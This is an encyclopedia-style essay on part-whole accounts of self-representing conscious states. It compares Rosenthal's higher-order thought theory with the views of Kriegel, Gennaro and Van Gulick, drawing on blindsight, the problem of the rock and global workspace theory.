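# Part-whole accounts of how a mental state can represent itself

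## Higher-order theory and the problem of a state that represents itself

In part-whole theories of consciousness, a conscious mental state has parts, one of which represents another. When someone consciously sees the red of a ripe tomato, for example, one part of the state represents the colour and a second part represents the seeing of it. Philosophers began to develop these theories in the mid-1990s as an amendment to higher-order theories, according to which a mental state is conscious because the person who has it is aware of having it. Most higher-order theorists locate that awareness in a separate mental state, but part-whole theorists locate it inside the conscious state.

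The word "conscious" has several uses. A person is conscious when awake, and conscious of a tomato when perceiving it. Perceptions, desires and pains can also be conscious or unconscious, and it is this property of mental states that both groups want to explain.

### Conscious and unconscious seeing

The standard everyday case comes from David Armstrong, one of the founders of modern higher-order theory. A driver whose mind has been elsewhere for many kilometres "comes to" and realises that he was not aware of the road. He must have been seeing it, or he would have crashed. But he may have seen the road consciously and forgotten it at once.

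That doubt is harder to raise about blindsight, which neuropsychologists have studied in the laboratory for decades. In blindsight, damage to the primary visual cortex leaves patients apparently blind in one region of the visual field. Yet when experimenters ask them to guess whether a grating there is horizontal or vertical, or whether a letter is an X or an O, they guess remarkably well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, they can also grasp objects there with 80 percent or more of normal accuracy and catch a ball thrown from the blind side, all without conscious awareness.

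Higher-order theorists say that the ordinary perceiver is aware of seeing, while the patient is not. Rosenthal (2026), in *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, treats it as common sense, before any theory, that nobody would call a state conscious if the person in it were wholly unaware of it. This observation is called the transitivity principle. A theory must then explain what the awareness consists in.

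### Lycan's argument

William Lycan, an American philosopher, put the case for higher-order theory into a two-page paper in 2001. Kriegel (2007), in *The Same-Order Monitoring Theory of Consciousness*, restates the argument in four steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. A mental state is unconscious if its subject is completely unaware of it.
2. So if a mental state is conscious, its subject is aware of it.
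3. To be aware of something, one must represent it.
4. So if a mental state is conscious, its subject has a representation of it.

The conclusion gives only a necessary condition for consciousness. A patient who learns from a therapist that she has repressed anger now represents that anger, but it may remain unconscious.

Fred Dretske, who defended a theory without higher-order states, argued that a person can have a conscious experience without being aware of having it. He imagined someone who looks carefully at two pictures that are alike except that one has an extra spot. The viewer consciously sees every spot, including the extra one, without noticing any difference between the pictures. Several higher-order theorists replied that the viewer may well be aware of seeing the extra spot and still fail to realise that it distinguishes the pictures. The reply seems right, and it blocks the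 counterexample, but it gives Dretske no positive reason to accept the theorists' starting point, that people are aware of having their conscious experiences.

Another response, from Robert Lurz, is that being aware of one's perception may just mean being aware of what one perceives, in which case the argument doesn't require any representation of a mental state. In *State consciousness*, Kauffmann replies that the absent-minded driver is also in some sense aware of the road. Lurz's reading would therefore make the driver's seeing conscious, leaving no contrast between conscious and unconscious seeing to explain.

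Kauffmann's more important point concerns Lycan's argument, which concludes that a conscious state is one represented by "another of the subject's mental states". The word "another" doesn't follow, because the premises require only that the conscious state be represented, and a state could meet that requirement by representing itself. Lycan mentioned this possibility in a 2004 footnote but, as Kauffmann notes, dismissed it without argument.

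### Rosenthal's theory

David Rosenthal has the best-known theory on which the representation is another state. Suppose a person sees a red tomato. Let F be the first-order visual state that represents the tomato as red, and let H be the higher-order state that represents F, with a content something like "I am seeing red". For Rosenthal, F is conscious if and only if H accompanies it. H must be a "noninferential, nondispositional, assertoric thought" that one is oneself in F. *From HOTs to Self-Representing States* (Raymont 2005) quotes this formula to criticise it.

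In the formula, "noninferential" excludes the therapy patient, who reaches the thought about her anger by a conscious inference from what the therapist says. Rosenthal allows unconscious processing on the way to H, because what matters to him is that the awareness seems direct to the person who has it. "Nondispositional" means that H has to occur. Peter Carruthers has defended a rival theory on which it is enough that F could give rise to such a thought, but Rosenthal objects that merely being disposed to think about something does not make one aware of it. "Assertoric" means that H affirms that one is seeing red, since wondering whether one is seeing red would not make one aware of seeing it. The thought also has to be about oneself. Weisberg and Rosenthal (2025), in *Higher-order theories of consciousness*, point out that even if I somehow became directly aware of your state, that would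 not make it conscious.

If the higher-order thought H also had to be conscious, it would need a third-order thought about it, which would need a fourth-order one, and so on without end. Rosenthal therefore holds that H is normally unconscious and becomes conscious only in introspection, when a third-order thought represents it.

This theory is extrinsic because it holds that something outside F makes F conscious. Rosenthal gives two reasons for treating F and H as distinct states. The first is a default rule that different mental functions call for different states unless there is reason to think otherwise. The second is an argument about mental attitudes such as believing, doubting and desiring, which Rosenthal and Weisberg set out in *Higher-order theories of consciousness* (2008). Suppose that I consciously doubt that it will rain. The awareness of my doubt has to be assertoric, and doubting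 is not. They argue that we tell mental states apart by their attitudes and that no single state has two, so the doubt and the awareness of it must be two states. This is a good argument against anyone who says that H is F. It has less force against someone who says that the doubt and the awareness are two parts of something larger, because that person already grants that there are two items with two attitudes, and the dispute is over what they compose.

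### Why put the awareness inside the state?

One motive is that we seem to be aware of our conscious states immediately. When I see red, I don't find out that I am seeing red. But Kriegel argues that on the extrinsic theory, F normally helps cause H, so a process that takes time separates the state from our awareness of it. Rosenthal granted in 1993 that making the awareness internal to the state would remove the problem, but he thought this unnecessary. The awareness only has to seem unmediated, and it will if the process that leads to it is unconscious.

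Kriegel replies that a conscious inference can start only from conscious premises, and F is not conscious until H exists. So no process that leads from F to H could be a conscious inference, and Rosenthal's requirement would exclude nothing that begins with F. I think this proves less than Kriegel wants, because the requirement forbids conscious inference from any source, including the therapist's word, and the therapy case is the kind of case it has to exclude.

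A second motive is the conviction that what it is like to see red belongs to the experience itself and doesn't depend on how some other state is related to it. Kriegel supports this with an argument about causes. Philosophers commonly hold that a state's causal powers depend only on its intrinsic properties, since causation works locally. If F's being conscious consists in its relation to H, then being conscious adds nothing to what F can do. A theory on which H changes F, and the change has effects, would be about how consciousness arises. Rosenthal's claim is about what consciousness consists in, and it allows F to become conscious without changing.

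Higher-order theorists have mostly replied by playing down the causal role of consciousness. Rosenthal says that a headache makes people reach for aspirin whether or not they are aware of it. Kriegel answers that the theory seems to leave consciousness no causal role at all, not even a small one. Weisberg and Rosenthal regard the conviction behind the objection, that consciousness is intrinsic to a state, as a theory that people mistake for common sense. That seems fair, since how experience seems to the person who has it doesn't settle its structure.

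Another worry was that H, as a separate state, might misrepresent F or occur without any F. The simplest way to meet all these concerns at once is Franz Brentano's 1874 view that every conscious state represents both something in the world and itself. Seeing a red tomato would then be one state with two objects, the tomato and the seeing.

### Why nothing seems able to represent itself

It is hard to explain how a state could represent itself, at least for philosophers who want a naturalistic account of representation, one that explains how a brain state can be about something by appeal to relations that the natural sciences could recognise. The most familiar proposals are causal. Very roughly, a visual state represents red because red things normally cause states of that kind. If representing something requires a causal relation to it, a state could represent itself only by causing itself,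 and nothing causes itself.

Gerken, in *A puzzle about mental self-representation and causation*, describes a conflict between three widely accepted claims: some thoughts intrinsically represent themselves, mental representation is subject to a causal constraint, and nothing causes itself. Relaxing the causal constraint just for self-representation doesn't help much. Levine, in *Subjective Consciousness*, a review of Kriegel's 2009 book of the same name, remarks that on a causal view either everything represents itself or nothing does. If a state bears some trivial relation to itself, so does everything else, including a stone.

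The obstacle is more serious on some theories of content than on others. In teleosemantic theories such as Ruth Millikan's, what a sign represents depends on the history of its use, not on what causes it on a given occasion. A beaver slaps the water with its tail to warn of danger, and on Millikan's account the splash represents, among other things, the time at which it occurs. Williford, in *Representationalisms*, takes this to show that self-representation is unremarkable on such a theory. The example shows only that a sign could represent a feature of itself without causing itself, which is a little weaker, because the time of a splash is not the splash. Representing a feature of itself also isn't enough to make a sign conscious, since no one supposes that the splash is conscious.

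Another option is to let a state's content depend on its functional role, meaning what it does in the rest of the mind. Levine allows that this might make room for self-representation, but he thinks Kriegel would have to give up too much. Dretske's kind of theory already explains awareness by a state's availability for report and planning, without any higher-order representation. If a state represented itself just by being available in some such way, self-representation would add nothing to that explanation.

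So the obstacle is real for anyone who accepts a causal theory of content, but much less pressing for others. Kriegel appealed to parts because he wanted an account that would fit familiar naturalistic theories, including causal ones.

### Parts that are not pieces

Let W be the whole state that has F and H as parts. (In Kriegel's papers W is M, H is M* and F is M◊.) On the part-whole account, W is the conscious state, and the awareness is inside it because H is. This answers the worry about immediacy. F may still cause H, and that may take time, but W doesn't exist until H does, so no process leads from W to the awareness of W. The answer may be too easy, though, because the causal process between F and H is the same one that Rosenthal describes, and the account avoids the worry only by counting W rather than F as the conscious state.

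H is a proper part of W, which means a part that is not identical to the whole. Nothing is a proper part of itself, two things can't be proper parts of each other, and a proper part of a proper part of W is a proper part of W. Kriegel adds that he means logical parthood, not spatial or temporal parthood, so H need not be the left half of W or its last half-second.

Kriegel illustrates this with gladness. I can't be glad that the weather is nice without believing that it is nice. He calls this belief a logical part of the gladness, rather than a second mental act that happens to accompany it. In the same way, he suggests, the awareness of seeing red is part of consciously seeing red.

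The example makes the idea intelligible but leaves open what the relation is. The relation can't just be that one thing guarantees the other, because knowing that it is raining guarantees that it is raining, yet the rain is not part of anybody's knowledge. Kriegel acknowledges that logical parthood is hard to analyse and leaves the analysis for later. The example is also limited because the belief is about the weather and doesn't represent the gladness or any other part of it.

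Gladness raises another difficulty. Suppose H is a part of W and represents the whole of W. On a causal theory, W would have to be causally related to H. But a whole seems no more able to cause its own part than to cause itself. My gladness doesn't cause the belief it contains, and by the same reasoning my experience of red can't cause the awareness it contains.

### The hard-boiled egg

Kriegel avoids this problem by making F and H both proper parts of W and having H represent F. F can then cause H much as the tomato causes F, so a causal theory of content can appeal to that relation to explain how H represents F. Levine calls this a "two-vehicle-one-state" view, where a vehicle is the physical item that carries a content.

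The philosopher Amie Thomasson objected that two logical parts of a single thing cannot be causally related, just as a thing cannot be causally related to itself. Keith Lehrer replied on Kriegel's behalf with the example of a hard-boiled egg. Its hardness and its boiledness are both logical parts of it, yet the egg is hard because somebody boiled it, and this "because" is causal.

The egg example doesn't quite work as it stands. Calling an egg boiled describes its past. Ten minutes in hot water made it hard, but that event is over by the time the egg is on the table, and it's odd to call the event a part of the egg. F, by contrast, has to be present together with H if the two are to make up one experience. A running engine would be a better example. Burning fuel in the cylinder drives the piston, and the burning and the piston's movement are both parts of the engine's running. Causal relations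 between parts of one process are ordinary, so Thomasson's objection fails if F and H are parts in that sense.

An egg can be boiled without being hard, and it can be hard because it is frozen. Each feature can occur without the other, so it makes sense to say that one produced the other. The belief inside the gladness is not separable from it in this way, and that example lacked the causal relation. Kriegel's two examples are therefore in tension. F and H have to be distinct enough for F to cause H, but the more distinct they are, the more they look like Rosenthal's two states, and as Levine puts it, "calling two states 'one state' doesn't make them so".

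In the tomato example, F represents the tomato as red and causes H, which represents F. So no state has to cause itself, but the example doesn't yet include a state that represents itself. H represents F, which is only a part of W, and nothing so far represents W.

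## 1995 to 2006: The higher-order thought counted as part of the conscious state

The simplest way to join F and H is to put one inside the other, as Bernard Kobes proposed in *Telic higher-order thoughts and Moore's paradox* (1995). Like Rosenthal, he held that a state is conscious because of a thought about it, but he required F to be a constituent of that thought. For Rosenthal, H can occur without F, just as I can think about a letter that nobody sent. Kobes's requirement rules this out, because a thought can't occur without its constituents.

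The requirement is a problem for causal theories of content, on which H represents F because F causes H. F would have to cause a thought that already contains F. F could perhaps cause the rest of the thought, the part that classifies the seeing as mine and as a seeing of red. But then F and the rest of the thought are two parts of something larger, and it would be more natural to call only the rest H.

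A year later, Rocco Gennaro proposed an arrangement of this kind in *A Theory of State Consciousness* (1996), a chapter of a book defending higher-order thought theory. He calls it the wide intrinsicality view, and he defended it again in a 2006 chapter and in his 2012 book *The Consciousness Paradox*.

### Two parts, one about the other

For Gennaro, consciously seeing a red tomato is a complex state W with two parts. F represents the tomato as red, and H, which he calls a metapsychological thought, represents F. F is not about H, and H is about neither itself nor W. The view is "wide" because Gennaro counts both parts as belonging to the conscious state, while Rosenthal counts only F. It is an "intrinsicality" view because whatever makes W conscious is inside W.

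For this reason, Gennaro (2015), in *The 'of' of Intentionality and the 'of' of Acquaintance*, describes conscious states as having a kind of "self-referential" element. They refer to themselves only in a modest sense, much as someone who scratches his own foot touches himself only because his hand touches his foot.

In the 2006 chapter, Gennaro placed his view between Rosenthal's theory and what he called pure self-referentialism, which is close to Brentano's idea that a conscious state is directed at itself as a whole. On the pure view, F and H are the same state. Gennaro objects that H's being about F could not then explain why F is conscious, because H would add nothing to F. H also could not be unconscious while F was conscious. If F and H are instead two parts of one state, H can be unconscious and still make F conscious.

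### Why the higher-order part is unconscious

Gennaro agrees with Rosenthal that H is normally unconscious, partly to avoid the same endless series of higher-order thoughts. He also appeals to his own experience, which he finds completely outer-directed when he isn't introspecting, with no accompanying consciousness of the experience itself.

Kriegel thinks this self-awareness is conscious but peripheral, a little like awareness of the edge of the desk while reading a screen. Gennaro replies that the clearest cases of inattentive consciousness, such as peripheral vision, are all awareness of the outside world and give no evidence of peripheral awareness of one's own mental states. In 2008 he concluded that anyone who thinks self-awareness accompanies every outer-directed conscious state does better to hold that it is unconscious.

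We can't easily decide between the two philosophers' views by introspection. To check whether I was conscious of my experience while absorbed in a film, I have to shift my attention from the film to the experience, and both philosophers agree that I am conscious of the experience then.

Gennaro finds a precedent for his view in Jean-Paul Sartre. According to Sartre, when I am aware of a chair I am also aware of my awareness, though not as a separate object, and this second awareness helps to constitute the first. He put the "of" in "consciousness (of) self" in brackets, explaining that only grammar forced him to use it. This inner awareness closely resembles an H that is part of W. But Sartre seems to have rejected unconscious mental states altogether, so it could hardly be an unconscious thought. Gennaro (2002), in *Jean-Paul Sartre and the HOT Theory of Consciousness*, cites a passage that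 suggests otherwise, in which a reader forgets his pain and later finds that it had been there all along. Even so, he grants that Sartre's position is not entirely consistent with higher-order theory on this point.

The structure is different in introspection. If I shift my attention from the tomato to my seeing of it, I have a conscious thought about the seeing, and Gennaro holds that this thought is "entirely distinct" from its target. The thought is conscious because it is accompanied by an unconscious third-order thought about it, and the two form a complex state of their own. Gennaro distinguishes a brief focus on a pain or a desire from longer, deliberate reasoning about one's mental states, but counts both as introspection.

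It is less clear what happens to the original H when introspection begins. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the usual account is that the unconscious higher-order thought becomes conscious. If that happens to the H inside W, then H must become a state separate from W, and something else has to keep F conscious. Alternatively, H remains part of W and a new thought appears. That fits Gennaro's view better, because my seeing of the tomato stays conscious when I introspect it.

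### Can a conscious state have an unconscious part?

If a conscious state has an unconscious higher-order thought as a part, the state may seem to be both conscious and unconscious. Woolley (2014), in *A Critical Assessment of the Higher Order Thought Theory of Consciousness*, traces this objection to a 2006 paper by Kriegel and sets out Gennaro's replies. Gennaro's main reply is that the objection commits the fallacy of division by assuming that what is true of a whole must be true of each of its parts. A crowd can fill a stadium, for example, although no one person in it does. He adds that the senses take in a great deal of information that people never become aware of, so there is no reason to expect them to be aware of everything in a conscious state.

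This removes the contradiction. Woolley still finds it odd that we could be unaware of an element of our own consciousness, and the objection has some force when that element is H. An early stage of colour processing could be an unconscious part of seeing red without seeming odd, but H is the awareness that is supposed to distinguish conscious seeing from blindsight. Gennaro says that the whole of W becomes conscious, but also that the person is consciously aware only of the content of F. If so, the person never experiences H in ordinary perception, and Gennaro needs some reason other than what the experience is like for counting H as part of the conscious state.

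### Intrinsic to what?

Gennaro's best-known reason for counting the higher-order thought as part of the conscious state is that consciousness seems to belong to the state that has it, unlike a relational property such as being somebody's cousin. Rosenthal's reply that how consciousness seems is a poor guide to its structure applies here too. He calls a property intrinsic if having it does not consist, even in part, in a relation to something else. He also argues that if consciousness were intrinsic in this sense, it would be simple and unanalysable, and nobody could hope to explain it.

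Gennaro rightly calls this a false dilemma, because an intrinsic property can have a structure as long as the thing that has it does. A table, for example, is stable because of how its legs and top fit together. Its stability isn't a relation to anything outside the table, yet a carpenter can explain it. W could likewise be conscious because of how its parts are related.

The reply establishes only that consciousness could be intrinsic to W. F's being conscious still consists in its relation to H, which is not a part of F, so consciousness is extrinsic to F on both theories by Rosenthal's definition. Whether Gennaro has preserved the conviction he started from depends on whether it was about F or W. When it seems to me that consciousness belongs to my seeing of the tomato, "my seeing" could refer to F at least as easily as to W, particularly since I experience only F's content.

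Gennaro also argues from neuroscience. In *Misrepresentation, Empty HOTs, and Intrinsic HOTs*, Gennaro (2015) thinks that when researchers find the true neural correlates of consciousness, the brain activity that goes with conscious experience, they are far more likely to treat them as part of conscious brain states than as something outside those states. Woolley objects that Gennaro gives no argument for this. Woolley also cites a 2011 paper in which Hakwan Lau and Rosenthal locate first-order perceptual states in early sensory regions and higher-order states mainly in the prefrontal and parietal cortex.

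Neither side gains much here. Even if conscious seeing turned out to depend on activity in both places, neuroscientists could describe the same recordings as showing either one state spread over two regions or two states that interact.

### The problem of the rock

Gennaro also claims an advantage over Rosenthal on a problem that Alvin Goldman raised in 1993. A rock does not become conscious when someone has a belief about it, so why should a mental state? Either a suitable thought about a rock makes the rock conscious, or higher-order theorists have left out something that consciousness requires. Brons (2017), in *The Problem of the Rock and the Grammar of Consciousness*, notes that Leopold Stubenberg named the problem in 1998 and that Robert Van Gulick later posed nearly the same one about a desk lamp.

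Rosenthal replied in 1997 that the question rests on a misunderstanding. His theory doesn't require F to change when it becomes conscious, and someone who expects a change is already assuming that consciousness is intrinsic. Alex Byrne doubted that Goldman's argument needs this assumption. He thought the argument was more likely to lead to the intrinsic view than to depend on it.

Brons defends higher-order theory with a point about grammar. "John is eating a steak" implies "John is eating", while "Jane opens the door" implies "the door opens". The subject of the shorter sentence is the person who acts in the first case and the thing acted on in the second. "Conscious" can work in both ways. When Jake is conscious of his thought about breakfast, we can say that Jake is conscious and that the thought is conscious, but the thought is conscious only in the sense that somebody is conscious of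 it. In that sense a rock is conscious whenever someone looks at it. This sounds strange but is harmless, since it doesn't mean that the rock is aware of anything.

The grammatical point shows that higher-order theory doesn't imply that a rock can think. It doesn't help Gennaro, who borrows Thomas Nagel's phrase and uses "conscious state" to mean a state that there is something it is like to be in. My looking at a rock doesn't give the rock any such state, and Goldman can still ask why my thinking about F should make F such a state.

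Rosenthal can say more, because he takes H to be the thought that I am in a certain state. I can be in pain, or in a state of seeing red, but I can't be in a rock in that sense, so an ordinary thought about a rock is the wrong kind of thought. This explains why rocks don't qualify, but it doesn't explain how a thought could ever give rise to experience.

Gennaro's own answer begins with Lycan's earlier distinction between mental states and everything else. For Gennaro, a mental state is something with a suitable causal role in an organism, or a suitable process in its brain, and a rock is neither. Woolley worries that this may just restate the fact that rocks can't be conscious. Being in the head is not enough either, since a rock lodged in someone's skull would not be conscious.

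So Gennaro adds that F and H must belong to one complex state, and that their concepts must match at least in part. He thinks a clash between them would prevent the conscious experience. For example, F might represent a coloured object, and H might classify F as a perception of a red strawberry. A rock has no concepts for H to match, so it can't be part of W. Woolley objects that Gennaro doesn't explain why consciousness should require a match. He also thinks the requirement may be too easy to meet. If F contains only the concepts of an object and a colour, then the concepts of a banana and yellow match it as well as the concepts of a strawberry and red.

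Putting F and H into one state doesn't give Gennaro a better answer to the rock problem than Rosenthal's. The rock is excluded because it isn't mental and has no content, and Rosenthal can say the same while keeping F and H separate. Woolley suggests that Rosenthal could also reply that the system that produces higher-order thoughts may only be able to represent things in the same brain. This would also explain why my thoughts don't make your mental states conscious.

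Gennaro may have an advantage in another part of his theory. Rosenthal allows F to become conscious without changing, but Gennaro has argued since 1996 that H changes F's content by applying concepts to it. My thinking about a rock doesn't change the rock, because nothing passes from the thought to the rock. F and H are in the same brain, so H could act on F, which makes F's becoming conscious seem less mysterious. But a theorist who counted F and H as two states could give the same explanation, because separate states in one brain can also act on each other.

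### Concepts and feedback

Gennaro also uses the application of concepts to explain what joins the two parts. The idea comes from Immanuel Kant, who held that experience requires two faculties. Through sensibility we passively receive information about objects, and with the understanding we actively bring that information under concepts. Kant called the process of combining what we receive into a unified experience "synthesis".

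In Gennaro's version, some sensory information becomes an unconscious mental state, F. F becomes conscious only when the understanding applies concepts to it, and Gennaro takes H to be that application. I consciously see a blue house as a blue house partly because H applies the concepts "blue" and "house" to my perception. Armstrong and Lycan had treated H as an inner perception, but Gennaro prefers to call it a thought because he thinks perception is too passive to do what the understanding does.

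Wine tasting offers some everyday support for the idea that concepts alter experience. People who take a wine-tasting course learn concepts such as "dry" and "heavy", and afterwards the wine tastes different to them. But Rosenthal also uses this example, so it can't show that H is part of the state it affects.

Another difficulty concerns which concepts H applies. "Blue" and "house" are concepts of things in the world. Applying the concept of a house to visual information is a way of representing a house, and a first-order state could do that. H is supposed to represent the seeing, so it also needs the concept of seeing, or something like it. Gennaro accepts that F has simple concepts of its own, such as the concept of an object. F therefore also applies concepts to what the senses provide, so applying them can't by itself make H a thought about F or join H to F.

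A more concrete suggestion is that feedback loops in the brain might join H and F in this way. In the visual system, signals travel from early areas to later ones and back again. If H depended on activity in the later areas and F on activity in the early ones, H could alter F, the altered F could then affect H, and so on. Each would depend partly on the other's continuing influence, which is a better reason to call them one state than the fact that H is about F.

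Gennaro does not think H has to be in the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead that Lau and Rosenthal emphasise. He cites experiments by Rafael Malach and colleagues, who found that people absorbed in a film had widespread brain activity but little in the prefrontal cortex. He proposes other sites for H, including parts of the parietal cortex. The experiments are evidence that people can have conscious experiences with little prefrontal activity, but not that H was occurring somewhere else. An opponent of higher-order theories could just as well conclude that there was no H.

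### One state or two?

One objection is that the unity of W is merely notional, meaning that it reflects a decision about how to count states and nothing in the mind itself. Two philosophers could agree about F, about H, and about every effect each has on the other, while one counts two states and the other counts one state with two parts. It is hard to see what they would disagree about. According to Woolley, Rosenthal has said he regards the difference between his theory and Gennaro's as terminological.

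Gennaro's later definition gives the objection some force. He says that F is conscious if and only if the person has a suitable unconscious thought H about F, and F and H are both proper parts of a complex conscious state. Only the last condition separates this from Rosenthal's theory, and it uses the word "conscious" to define being conscious. Gennaro could drop the word and require only a complex state, but that condition excludes nothing if every F forms a complex state with a thought about it.

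Gennaro replies that the two theories differ in substance. He argues that his own better explains how higher-order concepts shape experience, fits the neurophysiological facts better, and deals better with the problem of the rock. As we have seen, what he says about concepts and the rock doesn't depend on counting F and H as one state. Rosenthal thinks H could produce an experience on its own, whereas Gennaro thinks there has to be an F as well, and this disagreement is certainly about more than wording. But someone who counts F and H as separate states could also insist that both must exist, and Gennaro says that defenders of the extrinsic theory could and should adopt much of what he says about error.

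Gennaro's best reply appeals to neural feedback. Suppose that F and H could both occur without any signals passing between them, and that F would not be conscious in that case. Then W would exist only when the feedback loop was running, and its unity would be a fact about the brain, however we counted states. To give this reply, Gennaro would have to say that the loop is necessary, not just that the brain may happen to work that way. A neuroscientist could in principle test this by interrupting the feedback while leaving the activity behind F and H in place. If the person still consciously saw red, the loop would not be what makes F and H into a conscious state. Kriegel later pressed the question of whether W is anything more than the sum of F and H.

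## 2001 to 2006: First-order states recruited into a higher-order global state

Gennaro starts with a perception and a thought about it, and then has to explain what makes them one state. Robert Van Gulick instead argued, in three papers published between 2001 and 2006, that a perception becomes conscious when it joins an integrated state that extends across much of the brain. No separate thought about the perception has to occur, because the organisation of the larger state already embodies some grasp of what the perception is about.

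Van Gulick calls the large state a higher-order global state. He uses the term "higher-order" because he agrees with Rosenthal that consciousness involves awareness of one's own mental states. But in the last of the three papers, *Mirror, mirror -- is that all?* (2006), he points out that consciousness and self-awareness come in many forms and degrees. So he asks how one particular kind of consciousness is related to one kind of self-awareness, which is much more modest than the thought "I am seeing red".

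### The global workspace

The idea of a brain-wide state comes from global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the late 1980s. Baars described the mind as many specialised processes that do things like recognise faces, guide the hand and find words. Most of them work unconsciously and share little with each other. At any moment, some information enters a "workspace" that broadcasts it to all the other processes. *Global Workspace Dynamics* (Baars, Franklin and Ramsoy, 2013) describes the workspace as a hub where loosely connected elements combine their signals and pass on the result.

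On this theory, I consciously see a tomato when my perception of it is broadcast, which lets me name it, reach for it, remember it or wonder whether it is ripe. The workspace need not be a single place in the brain. In the version that the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his group developed, the broadcast depends partly on two-way signals between the area that holds the perception and attention mechanisms in the frontal and parietal cortex.

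The broadcast is about the tomato and doesn't require a representation of the perception itself. Most philosophers therefore regard global workspace theory as a rival to higher-order theory, but Van Gulick thinks the two belong together.

### From unconscious to conscious perception

In a later paper, *Understanding Consciousness*, Van Gulick describes an experiment that can illustrate the theory. Experimenters show someone a picture of a tree for 40 to 50 milliseconds, followed by a second picture, the mask, which stays up for longer. People usually report seeing only the mask, but they are then more likely to take the word "palm" to mean a tree than a part of the hand. So they have an unconscious first-order perception, F, which was processed far enough for the brain to recognise a tree.

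The next step is what Van Gulick calls recruitment. Brain scans show that seen and unseen pictures both set off activity from the first visual areas to the inferior temporal cortex, which helps to recognise objects. When people consciously see the picture, the activity also spreads to the frontal cortex, which sends signals back and keeps the visual activity going. On Van Gulick's theory, F is now part of the global state.

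Recruitment changes F's links to other systems. The unseen tree could slightly influence how the person read one word. Once the tree is seen, the person can talk about it, remember it and make plans involving it, and the person's other experiences can affect how the brain processes it. Van Gulick concludes that the person is thereby aware of F. *Phenomenal consciousness with infallible self-representation* (Kidd 2009) quotes a passage from the 2006 paper in which the global state has "a heightened degree of reflexive self-awareness", realised by the organisation of the global state and not by a separate state directed at F.

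Experiments on binocular rivalry are also relevant to recruitment. Researchers show a face to one eye and a city scene to the other, and people report seeing the two pictures alternately. Faces and scenes activate different brain regions. Both regions stay active throughout, but the one for the picture the person currently sees becomes more active, partly because of signals from frontal and other areas.

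These findings fit the recruitment account, though Van Gulick is cautious about them. Some researchers think signals going back and forth within the visual cortex are enough for conscious seeing. The frontal activity might also be a cause of consciousness, or an effect such as preparing to report the picture, rather than part of it. Even if it is part of conscious seeing, the scans show only a perception entering a larger network, not the last step, in which the larger state includes awareness of that perception. Global workspace theory predicts the same entry into a network without any such awareness.

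The theory also rearranges the parts. W is now the global state and F is one of its parts, but H is no longer a separate part. In Gennaro's account one part represents another, whereas in Van Gulick's the organisation of the whole carries a grasp of F. W still does not represent itself, because it grasps F, not itself.

### Grasping a content without describing it

Van Gulick doesn't rely on a causal theory of content. Such a theory would be a problem for this arrangement, because F would have to cause a whole that contains F. According to Picciuto (2011), in *Addressing Higher-Order Misrepresentation with Quotational Thought*, Van Gulick uses a teleosemantic theory that emphasises a sign's "consumers", the systems that use it. On this theory, what a state represents depends partly on the role it has adapted to play for those systems. For example, a beaver's splash means danger partly because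 other beavers respond to it by diving.

Philosophers call the aboutness of mental states "intentionality", so Van Gulick calls a grasp of what a state is about "meta-intentionality". A process has implicit meta-intentionality if it has adapted to the content of the states it works on, so that it responds differently to states with different contents. The process doesn't have to contain any description of those states.

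His model is an experiment on rats that John Garcia and Robert Koelling published in 1966. They gave rats flavoured water from a spout, and each lick also set off a flash of light and a click. They then made some of the rats ill with X-rays or a toxin, and gave others electric shocks. Finally, they tested the flavour separately from the flash and click. The rats that had been ill avoided the flavoured water but not the "bright, noisy" water. The rats that had received shocks did the opposite.

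Every rat had received both signals from the same licks, so the results don't fit the idea that animals connect any signal with any consequence equally well. Rats connect illness with tastes, and pain from outside with sights and sounds. This is useful for an animal that can be poisoned by its food. Van Gulick takes the process that forms these connections to involve some understanding of what a taste is about, namely something the rat has swallowed, without requiring the rat to have a thought about its own state of tasting.

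The experiment supports the claim that learning is selective in a useful way, but it is harder to tell whether learning is selective about content. The rat's brain may simply connect signals from the tongue's nerves with signals from the gut, whatever those signals represent, and Garcia and Koelling's results would be the same. A defender of teleosemantics can reply that this wiring evolved because signals from the tongue carry information about food, and that being adapted to a content requires no more than that.

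On this reply, meta-intentionality requires very little. People blink when something flies towards their eyes, and the reflex evolved because of what certain visual signals are about. If that is enough, the blink reflex has a grasp of the content of a visual state. Van Gulick can accept this, since he says that these processes are sub-personal, meaning that they go on in parts of the organism and are not things the person does or thinks. He also needs only a simple starting point for building something richer.

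The rat experiments don't show how to get from there to consciousness. The rat would learn in the same way whether or not it was conscious of the taste, and Garcia and Koelling did not investigate whether it was. Van Gulick proposes that when a state is linked to very many systems, each adapted to its content in its own way, the links add up to awareness of the state. It isn't absurd to expect a large enough difference in organisation to produce a difference in kind. Van Gulick mentions that a century ago some biologists thought no arrangement of lifeless molecules could be alive. Biologists eventually showed in detail how molecules copy themselves and build cells, but there is no comparable account of how many small adaptations to F become an awareness of F.

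### A point of view

Even a very rich set of adaptations to F might fail to represent the person who has F. Rosenthal's H represents me as seeing red, while the process in the rat connects a taste with an illness without attributing the taste to anyone. In *Understanding Consciousness*, Van Gulick suggests where the "I" could come from. He says an experience is always an experience for someone, just as there can't be a pain that nobody feels. On his view, a state can be conscious only if it belongs to a set of representations that fit together as if from the point of view of a single self.

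A photograph similarly implies a position for the camera without showing the camera. Dennett and Tim Bayne had already described the self as "virtual" in a similar sense, comparing it to the character from whose point of view a story makes sense. Van Gulick wants a self that is more real than a character in a novel, and he identifies it with the whole system of experiences, once they cohere in the right way.

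This gives "implicit self-awareness" a clearer meaning. When I look at the tomato, I see it as in front of me and within reach, so my perception involves a point of view even if I have no thoughts about myself. But coherence from a point of view can't be enough for consciousness. The images in a flight simulator fit together as the view from one cockpit, and no one thinks they are experiences. Van Gulick does not claim that every coherent set of representations is enough, and the global state has many other features. Still, the example shows that a point of view can be present without awareness, so some other feature has to explain why anyone has that point of view.

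### Does the perception survive?

Van Gulick's wording leaves it unclear whether F survives being recruited into the global state. He writes of "transforming" an unconscious state into a conscious one, which suggests that F no longer exists afterward, like an egg that has been baked into a cake. But in the same passage he calls F a component of the state that has recruited it, which suggests that the same F still exists as part of the new state.

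The rivalry experiments suggest that something of the first-order state survives when it is recruited into the global state. The region that processes faces is active before the face becomes conscious and remains active afterwards, though more strongly and under the influence of other regions. In that sense, this activity can be part of the global state just as a violinist is part of an orchestra.

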